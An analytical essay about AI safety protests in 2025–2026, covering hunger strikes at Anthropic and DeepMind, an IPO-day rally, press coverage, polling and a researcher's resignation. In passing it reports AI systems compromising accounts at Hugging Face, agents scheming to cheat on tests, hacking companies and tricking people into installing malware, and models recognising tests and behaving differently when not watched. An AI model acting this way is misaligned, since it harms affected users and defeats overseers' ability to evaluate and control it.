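The news articles showed a positive flank effect at both kinds of outlet. Articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after heavy recent coverage of that group, but stayed about the same after heavy coverage of Last Generation. The effect came from this difference, since journalists didn't become more favourable to the moderates after a blockade. The researchers suggest that repeated coverage of the same moderate group caused fatigue.

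Most of this faded over longer periods, except among readers of left-leaning outlets, whose comments grew more favourable to Fridays for Future as coverage accumulated. The odds of a more favourable comment rose by 14 per cent for every 100 articles about the moderates but by only 7 per cent for every 100 about the radicals. These readers had reacted best to the radicals in the short run, yet the radicals seem to have slowed the moderates' progress with them.

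After Last Generation's protests began, the odds of a favourable comment at right-leaning outlets dropped by about 39 per cent. Mayrhofer and colleagues don't count this as a flank effect, because they were looking for a change in the trend and this was a single drop in the level. Their caution is reasonable, since other events at the time could have caused the drop, but the result deserves more weight than their definition gives it. The study would not fully reassure a moderate organiser who feared guilt by association. The researchers also point out that angry commenters don't represent the public.

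They also suggest why laboratory studies tend to find more backlash than studies of real movements. Participants in an experiment are usually encountering a group for the first time, and they may feel an initial annoyance that would fade with repeated exposure. Germans had known Fridays for Future for years before Last Generation blocked a road, and could tell the two apart. Most people who hear about a hunger strike or a blockade over AI have never heard of any group in the movement. Their reactions may therefore be closer to those in the laboratory, and they may not know that there are moderates to compare the radicals with.

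## What did hunger strikes and arrests at AI companies achieve as signals?

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he left a letter with a security guard that day, asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to negotiate an international halt to the race. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

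Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old who had worked in AI for three years, mostly on safety research, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September in support of Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, came from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. Waite (2025) interviewed both men outside the office for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. Trazzi's only demand was that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly state that the company would halt development of frontier models, the most advanced kind, if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He told Waite he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

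In an essay for Business Insider (2025), Trazzi worded the demand differently and asked Hassabis to commit not to *release* another frontier model if the other leading companies agreed to the same. DeepMind could keep that promise and still build stronger models in private, so the promise would be easier to accept but less useful to anyone who fears what could happen inside the laboratory.

Accounts differ on when Trazzi stopped, but he announced the end of his fast in a post on Thursday 11 September, explaining that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. He had called 9 September day five, so he stopped on day seven. Waite's article describes him as still on strike on 11 September, but the interview took place on day four. Reichstadter was expecting a call from him when a reporter from The SF Standard visited on Friday 12 September, after the announcement. Sheremet,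 who had planned to fast for one to three weeks, carried on without him. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that the London strike was over by the time Reichstadter ended his own after 30 days.

### The audience on the pavement

In the Business Insider essay, Trazzi wrote that people's actions did not match the gravity of what they were talking about, and that his fast was about "aligning actions with beliefs". When someone says that AI could kill everyone but carries on as normal, listeners have reason to doubt that they mean it. Samuel Shadrach, another hunger striker, said in an interview on his eighth day that some people are alarmed but choose to stay calm in public, while others do not care at all. A stranger can't easily tell the two groups apart, and fasting is one way for alarmed people to show that they care.

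Some of the people the strikers most wanted to reach noticed them. Several researchers from Google DeepMind and from Meta's nearby office stopped to talk, though Waite saw many more walk past with their eyes on the floor. One part-time researcher came out during the interview because he thought the discussion was important. Adil, a 28-year-old student, said he passed Google every day and had never seen anyone protest there. He found the hunger strike "really shocking and interesting", but he was not a typical bystander. He had organised protests in Pakistan and belonged to groups that lead pro-Palestinian protests in Britain.

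A construction worker in Anthropic's San Francisco building gave Reichstadter a bottle of water, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with him and said she might fast too. She had started worrying about AI roughly three months earlier, after meeting Reichstadter and others at a protest against immigration policy. Her concerns included jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use. So the strike's visible supporters included people from outside AI safety circles, but Adil and Thomas Sorgen were both already used to protesting.

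One person who had only read about the strikes, a commenter on TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, respected the protesters for doing something in the real world. The commenter rolled their eyes at the "hyperbolic commentary" but didn't think the underlying concerns were baseless. The fast had convinced this reader that the strikers cared but had done little to show that they were right. This is only one comment, but it fits the theory well.

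### Did Hassabis meet the demand?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* treated this as going further than his other remarks that week, in which he said only that a slightly slower pace might be good.

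About four months after the fast, Hassabis gave an answer close to what Trazzi had asked for. But he said he would probably advocate a pause, which is weaker than saying that DeepMind would halt. He also said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), thought the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to be willing soon.

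Trazzi (2026) had already published his own assessment of the strike, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, on 8 January. It presented a 22-minute documentary and mentioned support from DeepMind employees and coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. In a later comment, Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did. "Finally" suggests that Hassabis was responding to the demand, but Trazzi did not say that the fast had caused it. Organisers of the March 2026 protest in San Francisco noted that a conditional pause had been the main demand in London, but did not claim credit for Hassabis's answer. When PauseAI (2026) marched in February, it cited his support in principle and called on other chief executives to follow him, but it did not credit the fast either.

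The fast could plausibly have influenced the exchange at Davos. Trazzi reported that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on Trazzi's letter, and he assumed that Hassabis had read it. Chang's question also resembled the demand, though a journalist could easily have thought of it without having heard of Trazzi. But Hassabis gave an older reason for his answer, saying that he was already on record about what he wanted and had always dreamed of scientists collaborating on the last steps towards AGI.

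Trazzi's choice of demand makes the question harder. He picked something Hassabis might well agree to, which improved his chances but also means that agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose Hassabis would have given this answer with a probability of 60 per cent if nobody had fasted, and the fast raised that to 70 per cent. Given that he did answer this way, the chance that the fast made the difference is

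(0.70 − 0.60) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 14 per cent

If Trazzi had demanded something Hassabis was only 10 per cent likely to say anyway, and the fast had raised that to 20 per cent, the same calculation would give 50 per cent. A hard demand would probably have failed, but if it had succeeded, the result would have been much more convincing.

### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

The next year's hunger strike outside Anthropic was about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. Elliot Callender, who is 22, began it on 23 November 2026. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, is dated 27 November, but Davis correctly described him as starting his fifth day then. Callender himself had called Thanksgiving, 26 November, day four.

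Callender promised to stop if any one of eight conditions was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) listed them all.

| What would end the strike | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Every Anthropic product carries a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
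| Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States | State or federal officials |
| He decides his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| Somebody offers a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
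| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| His health deteriorates past thresholds he has set | Nobody in particular |

The warning was the most achievable demand on Anthropic. It would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. It would also mention how long researchers had been discussing extinction, and the incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI compromised accounts at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at other services. TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic had already warned investors about such a catastrophe in the prospectus for its share offering. Callender was therefore asking it to give customers a much blunter version of that warning.

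Callender could stop whenever he thought his time was better spent elsewhere, so he had not committed to a strike of any particular length. That weakens his announcement as a signal, but not the days he has already gone without food. The medical limit on his strike lowers the chance that he will die, and with it the pressure on Anthropic. It needn't make him look less sincere, because someone who was only posing would presumably avoid ten days of hunger with or without that limit.

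Sky Parker joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reported him saying that Anthropic employees he had spoken to were sympathetic, as were some people he believed were connected to the investment firm a16z. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. On 2 December, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike. He intends to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic adds the warning.

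That plan gives Anthropic little reason to worry about being singled out, but it also shows every AI company what to expect after a concession. The earlier rule for when a target gives way includes this as part of F, the further strikes that a concession would encourage.

### A hundred people and four arrests

Four days before Callender began his fast, Anthropic's shares started trading in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and others gathered in New York. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports around four arrests. The San Francisco turnout was respectable for an AI safety protest, and about 4 per cent of the crowd made a personal sacrifice by being arrested.

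The crowd was evidence of broad concern that no single hunger striker could provide, but an official would have to discount it for two reasons. First, the occasion was exceptional. The biggest share offering in history gave people a particular reason to come that day, so she should have expected more people than at an ordinary picket. The turnout looks impressive compared with the two dozen at OpenAI in October, but not compared with the hundreds who marched in July. Second, the protesters had different worries. KQED mentioned fears of a financial bubble as well as fears that laboratories were using powerful models they could not control to speed up their own research. Some protesters called specifically for a ban on recursive self-improvement. If 40 of the 100 had come mainly because of the bubble, the official should count only 60 as evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

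The rally was better evidence than most that the protesters were right about the danger. The crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. Their presence was evidence about the danger whether or not police arrested them. For someone trying to judge whether the danger is real, the most useful fact about the day was probably that Coxon had worked at Anthropic.

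### One faster in the headlines, and a crowd

Reporters wrote about one person's fast and a crowd of a hundred within eight days of each other, which allows a rough comparison of how the two reached readers.

| Report | Main fact in the headline | Does the headline explain the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Rally: KQED | Four arrests | No |
| Rally: Pho | Arrests on the day of the share offering | No |
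| Rally: Katsuyama | Protests on the day of the share offering | No |
| Strike: Ferreira | Third day, possibly more than 40 | Yes, recursive self-improvement |
| Strike: TechSpot | Third day and the demand for a warning | Yes, "AI might kill everyone" |
| Strike: Davis | A hunger strike outside Anthropic | Yes, self-improving AI |

None of the headlines about the rally mentioned that more than a hundred people came. The headline and summary of *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) both focused on the arrests, so the four people arrested largely determined how the event looked to anyone who read no further. Katsuyama's summary instead described the protesters as AI researchers and community members. KQED opened with the arrests but explained the protesters' concerns in the next paragraph.

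All three headlines about Callender named what he was protesting against. A hunger strike has little action to describe, which may lead headline writers to give the reason for it, whereas arrests are an event in themselves. The share offering, which would have been news without any protesters, also competed for space in the rally's headlines. A fast also gives reporters a new number every day, so they could write about Callender on days five and ten, but the rally was over in an afternoon.

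The comparison makes the hunger strike look better than it should in some respects. The articles by Ferreira, TechSpot and Davis all appeared on technology sites, whose readers already follow AI, while the rally reached the general audience of Bay Area newsrooms. The three sites also did not decide fully independently to cover Callender, since Davis credited Ferreira's site with spotting the story. This resembles an informational cascade in the strict sense, and someone who saw three headlines might overestimate how many editors had independently judged the strike important.

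His message also changed as other sites repeated it. Ferreira reported Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days to pressure the company. After at least two other sites had passed the story on, InternetUA reported that he did *not* want to go beyond 40 days because he wanted to spare the company bad publicity. Ukrainian readers would have learned that a man was fasting outside Anthropic, but not that he was threatening the company with bad publicity.

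Press attention can also hurt a protest if a reporter looks closely at who is there. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the people at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. Calling them earnest acknowledges their sincerity, but the rest of the description suggests that they came from a small part of the population, which a headcount would not have shown.

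### What the strikes showed about breadth and sincerity

An official in an earlier example expected one hunger striker a year if concern about AI was narrow and two if it was wide. If she counts Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet in 2025 and Callender and Parker in 2026 as five separate decisions, the likelihood ratio for wide concern over the two years is 4.3, and her belief that concern is wide rises from 20 to 52 per cent. But Trazzi started in support of Reichstadter, Sheremet joined Trazzi, and Parker joined Callender, so counting each year's strikers as one group is closer to what happened. If she does that, and has the same expectations for groups as for individuals, the ratio is 0.54 and her belief falls from 20 to 12 per cent.

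Reichstadter had fasted before, for 14 days in April 2022, to make the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. This makes it even harder to believe that he was posing, since he has now accepted the same hardship for two causes that offered him no obvious private gain. But it also makes his later fast less informative about AI in particular, because he may need less provocation than most people. Callender was also a regular protester, having demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before his strike.

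Trazzi stopped after a week, on medical advice, because he had fainted. The length of his fast therefore reflects what his body could stand more than how much he cared, though a hostile observer could mistake it for weak conviction. People who compare strikers by the number of days they fasted will tend to rank them partly by physical endurance.

The strikers mostly relied on other people's authority to show that their warnings were accurate. Trazzi and Sheremet had studied AI, and Trazzi had worked on its safety, but neither had inside knowledge of DeepMind's systems. Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and thought Hassabis should act accordingly. Reichstadter made the same argument about Amodei, who had also signed it. A bystander who accepts this argument has learned something about the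 danger from Hassabis and Amodei, who know much more about AI than the strikers do. The hunger strike may have brought the statement to the bystander's attention, but it doesn't make the statement more credible.

### The argument among sympathisers

People who share the strikers' fears have argued about whether anyone should go on hunger strike. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the strikes as part of an attempt to turn AI safety from a niche concern into a popular cause, after years in which its advocates worked mostly behind the scenes. Pho described a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its openness to drastic measures. Much of the disagreement is about whether a hunger strike is meant to inform people or pressure a company.

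Mikhail Samin made the most detailed criticism, writing during the September 2025 strikes that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He argued that a hunger strike can be powerful if it has a just demand, a sensible strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He thought these strikes fell short because AI companies would not realistically grant such demands to a few outsiders. He also expected little coverage in the United States, where hunger strikes rarely become big news.

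Samin also objected to the content of the signal. He thought the public needed to hear that scientists believe AI might kill everyone, and why they believe it. A hunger strike can show that the strikers are sincere, but it gives people who don't already think AI development calls for one no reason to believe the strikers are right, and those people may conclude that the concern belongs to cranks. Samin added that the movement didn't need martyrs and that the strikers could help more if they ate, slept and thought clearly.

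Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike and not to his own. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop what it was doing, whereas Trazzi was asking Hassabis for a conditional statement that seemed reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Trazzi denied portraying Hassabis as a villain. His strike had already drawn some attention, with two pieces in Business Insider and three interviews in the previous 24 hours, and he said employees of several technology companies had been supportive. He said his motive was partly to help an ally, and he offered to review the results at the end of the year.

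Samin agreed that his criticism was mainly about Reichstadter but did not accept the rest. He said a hunger strike was a poor tool if Trazzi didn't want Hassabis to look like a villain for refusing. He also thought the conditional promise would achieve nothing directly, because the other companies would never all stop unless the US government made them. He would have preferred a demand that Hassabis ask governments to stop everybody. But he said he would change his mind somewhat if a story about the strikes went viral in America with a good message.

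Others in the discussion thought the conditional demand was the clever part. One self-described sceptic of the strikes thought that DeepMind would lose almost nothing by granting it, and might even benefit, while campaigners would get a valuable public statement. In the earlier rule about pressure, this demand made C, what DeepMind would lose by conceding, close to zero. That matters because p, the chance of a death, was also close to zero, since Trazzi stopped when he fainted and Sheremet had announced a limit of three weeks. Another commenter argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi whether or not he was prepared to die, and that if he was, he would be throwing away all the good he could do alive.

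That argument is persuasive if the strike was a threat, but less so if it was a signal, because a week of hunger can be informative even if nobody dies. The commenter reported that Trazzi's real plan was to encourage others by going first. This had worked at least once, with Sheremet, but critics worried about this kind of imitation. The forum commenter who called Reichstadter's fast an "extreme, costly signal" downvoted the post about it and reported it to the moderators, out of concern that attention within the community might lead others to harm themselves.

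The same commenter thought the fast would reach only people in effective altruism and related circles who already agreed. Samin raised a similar doubt about the sympathetic employees. Some people at DeepMind were extremely worried about AI before the fast, so their support need not mean that they had changed their minds, though he allowed that the strike might prompt them to talk to colleagues. Reports from the protest suggest that the commenter's claim is too strong, since Adil and the construction worker were not part of any AI safety community. But Adil was impressed by the act of protest, and Waite did not report that Adil had become more worried about AI.

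Research on other kinds of protest did not settle the argument. One participant who had reviewed studies of large non-violent protests was about 90 per cent confident that such protests work, but thought hunger strikes might be too different for the research to apply. This participant was undecided about hunger strikes, but thought many effective altruists were too quick to call them useless. Another participant suggested judging a protest by whether it attracts attention, whether the attention is generally positive, and whether anyone is lying or breaking the law. Samin thought attention was a very bad measure, because people also pay attention to crackpots.

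One participant observed that the chief executives' silence was at least some public evidence that they lacked empathy. That evidence seems to have been weak, or few people saw it. Anthropic had not publicly responded to Reichstadter by mid-September 2025, and there is little sign that this hurt the company. A reply would have given the story another day in the news and might have invited more strikers, so silence was probably the least harmful option for the company.

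### Who can take credit for the calls to slow down?

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for the kind of restraint that protesters had been demanding, but the leaders and reporters gave reasons other than the protests for these statements.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented data showing that AI was already speeding up the company's research, and warned that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic believed there was less and less time to deliberate and wanted people outside AI companies to be involved. A protester could welcome that, but Anthropic's evidence came from its own laboratory.

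In July, Fortune (2026) gave another reason, connecting growing support for a slowdown with the Hugging Face incident and with recursive self-improvement. It quoted Krueger, who later spoke at the November rally and who guessed that for many people it was "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". The same month, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks. Semafor reported that he blamed competition between companies for making the technology riskier. His proposal was closer to what Samin had wanted Trazzi to demand than to what Trazzi demanded, and the London strikers had not fasted for it.

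By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) was describing executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. None of the five hunger strikers had fasted outside OpenAI, yet its leaders came to say much the same as those of Anthropic and DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had faced other protests and its staff could read about the fasts. Still, if the hunger strikes had been a major cause, Anthropic and DeepMind should have moved sooner or further than OpenAI, and there is no clear sign that they did.

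Rapid progress in AI could have produced both the protests and the executives' statements, since Callender and Anthropic, in its warning, were both responding to it. A common cause would tend to make protests and statements appear together even if neither affected the other. The protests would often come first because a private citizen can start a hunger strike more quickly than a company can change its public position.

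Sometimes the influence clearly ran the other way, from executives to protesters. After a week in which Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both called for government intervention to pace AI development, Trazzi announced a "rapid-response" march from OpenAI to Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. The federal government had not answered the executives, so Stop the AI Race would ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Someone who knew only that the march and the statements happened around the same time could easily conclude that the march had helped cause the statements.

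Influence through employees is harder to rule out. Trazzi said that DeepMind staff supported him, and Callender said much the same about people at Anthropic. Both accounts come from the strikers, who heard mainly from employees willing to stop and talk. If 5 per cent of employees were sympathetic, and half of them stopped to talk but only 1 per cent of their colleagues did, about 72 per cent of a striker's conversations would be with sympathisers. He could honestly report that most of the employees he had met agreed with him, even though 95 per cent of the company's employees did not.

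## Do polls, open letters and resignations change how a small picket is read?

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reported the results of a national poll beneath a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The photograph alone might have made their concern look fringe, but the headline gave readers far better evidence of how many people shared it.

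A poll of 1,000 people chosen at random measures opinion with a standard error of at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. Thirty protesters add almost nothing to that, even if we treat them far too generously, as thirty extra people whom the pollster happened to pick and who all gave the same answer. If 640 of the original 1,000 had said that AI was developing too fast, the total would become 670 out of 1,030, and the estimate would rise from 64 to 65 per cent. In reality the protesters came because they were worried, and they would have given the same answer whether 20 or 80 per cent of the country agreed with them.

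The poll also protects the protesters from the opposite mistake. The official who saw thirty people and lowered the probability she gave to widespread concern from 20 to 2 per cent was judging only by turnout. With a good poll, she would have no reason to estimate how widespread concern is from a headcount.

### What the pollsters asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its margin of error is 2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1, so the poll is roughly as precise as a random sample of 1,140 people. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought development was too fast, and about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important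 for the government to keep AI under human control.

Several other pollsters asked similar questions in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a survey from February, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports one of voters in September. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, collects results from various firms, including Ipsos. Two more surveys were about policy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes one on regulation, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one on whether companies should build AI that far exceeds human abilities.

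| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| February, Pew Research Center | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| March, Ipsos, in Public Citizen | Does AI development need to slow down? | 66% agree |
| August, Rutgers | How strictly should government regulate AI? | Strictly 59%, minimally 25% |
| September, voters, Gold | How fast is AI moving? | Too fast, about half |
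| September, Labow | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| October, voters, Mousicos | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | More than half opposed |

The two September polls differ by about 14 points, far more than sampling error could explain. One covered voters and the other all adults, and small changes in wording can also affect how people answer. An official should therefore allow for an error of perhaps ten or fifteen points, several times the published margin. But even the lowest of these figures is about half the public, so concern about the speed of AI is not a fringe view in the United States.

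Someone may think that AI is developing too fast because it threatens her job, and still oppose the protesters' demands, such as the pause that PauseAI wants. The October question comes closest to what Stop AI is asking for, although opposing something in a survey is easier than supporting a permanent ban with all its consequences.

### Do people agree but hardly care?

An official who trusts the polls can ignore a tiny picket's turnout, because the polls are a better measure of how many people agree with the protesters. Or she can reason that if most people agree and almost none of them came, most people must not feel strongly. This treats turnout as evidence of intensity, which the poll questions about pace didn't measure.

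A small turnout is weaker evidence of public indifference than it seems. In a metropolitan area with 4 million adults, 64 per cent is about 2.6 million people, so a picket of thirty would contain one in every 85,000 of those who agree. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who care deeply and hear about a picket will go to it. If only one in twenty people heard about it, a turnout of thirty would suggest that 600,000 care deeply, or 23 per cent of those who agree. If half of them heard about it, the figure would be 60,000, or about 2 per cent. An official who doesn't know how well the organisers advertised can't tell from the turnout how many people care deeply.

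She can learn more by asking people what decides their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters this after the November 2026 midterm elections, and AI came last, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The Associated Press ran a much larger survey of about 80,000 voters (WGAU, *How America voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

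One per cent of voters can matter in a close race. In a district with 250,000 voters, that is 2,500 people. If four fifths of them voted for the candidate who promised to slow AI down, she would get 2,000 of their votes and her opponent 500. That lead of 1,500 would decide the race only if the rest of the district split almost evenly.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that another pollster, Blue Rose Research, found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This can be consistent with Buchanan's result, since a voter can care more about AI than about abortion and still vote on the price of groceries. It suggests that voters do care about AI, even if it is hardly anybody's first concern.

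The highest polling figure for votes deserves the most suspicion. Public Citizen's memo includes a poll in which 76 per cent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That wording gives a reason for only one of the answers. It also describes a candidate with no party and no other positions, unlike any candidate on a real ballot.

People who care a great deal about AI might also have reasons not to base their vote on it or protest about it. In the September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has to choose between them on something else, however worried she is.

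Others may feel that nothing they do would help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. His biggest worry was losing jobs, including his own, but he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." An official who took his absence from a picket as indifference would be wrong. In Lohmann's model, he is a citizen who stays home because he sees no chance that his presence would be decisive.

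Voters acted when they had an easy way to do so. In November, opponents of data centre construction won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community. However, a town doesn't usually hold such a vote until somebody has organised one, so the 41 places were probably more hostile to data centres than average. Their residents also had a particular building and site to consider. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, heard a vaguer concern from voters. In the webinar that Mills covered, he said they weren't angry about one specific thing that AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

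### Do officials know what the polls show?

All this assumes that the official reads polls, and research on American politicians gives reason to doubt it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates about what their constituents wanted on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Few state politicians can afford a good poll of their own district, but national polls on prominent issues are easy to find, and evidently those polls had not corrected the error.

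Broockman and Skovron think politicians may misjudge public opinion partly because of who contacts them. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones, so a politician who judged opinion by her inbox would think her district more conservative than it was. Picketers are also a self-selected group. An official who relies on such contact may take thirty protesters more seriously than a statistician would, or may conclude from months without a protest that her constituents are content. On AI, it is hard to predict which way she will err, because she may hear from technology companies as well as activists.

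In an April survey for Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation was picked by 93 per cent, and AI or data centres by 6 per cent. These answers don't show that staffers misjudged how many people want AI to slow down, because the question was about importance, and Buchanan's poll suggests that they had importance about right. But most of them would already have believed that few voters cared about AI when they saw a picket of thirty. They may believe it less firmly now. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to win theirs.

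A small group can show the polls to an official who doesn't know about them. If thirty protesters hand over the AP-NORC results with their demands, she doesn't have to infer public opinion from how many of them came. She still has to believe that the poll is sound, but she can check that without trusting the protesters.

Officials who already work on AI may be paying more attention to events than to opinion. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. They pointed to reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Polls can't show an official whether such reports justify alarm, so she needs to hear from people who know how the systems behave.

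### What Jacob Coxon gave up, and what he knew

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who appeared at the November rally outside Anthropic, had resigned from the company in September after four months there. Employees must stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep. He told Axios that none of his had vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later.

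Coxon's resignation is informative because of its timing. An employee who was bored, or who wanted to become famous as a whistleblower, could have waited two months and left with the stock. Axios contrasted Coxon with earlier researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. Giving up the stock also answers the common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful and their shares valuable, since Coxon no longer had a stake in Anthropic's valuation.

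But he did get attention in return. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios, and some people would value that as much as a good deal of stock. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a cynic could argue that he gained from embarrassing its competitor. However, his warning was about the whole industry and could have hurt OpenAI too.

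Coxon's inside knowledge matters more than what he lost. He said that AI models recognise when researchers are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, which affects whether companies can keep such systems under control. He also reported that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, which an outsider could predict almost as well.

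Outsiders can partly check his account of his colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that, after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's alignment lead also admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These statements are informative even without a resignation, because each man was admitting a problem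 that his employer would presumably rather not have.

Although most people would find Guido Reichstadter's 30-day fast harder than giving up stock they had never owned, a bystander couldn't learn anything new from it about how unreleased models behave, because he had no access to them.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. On the day it came out, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324.

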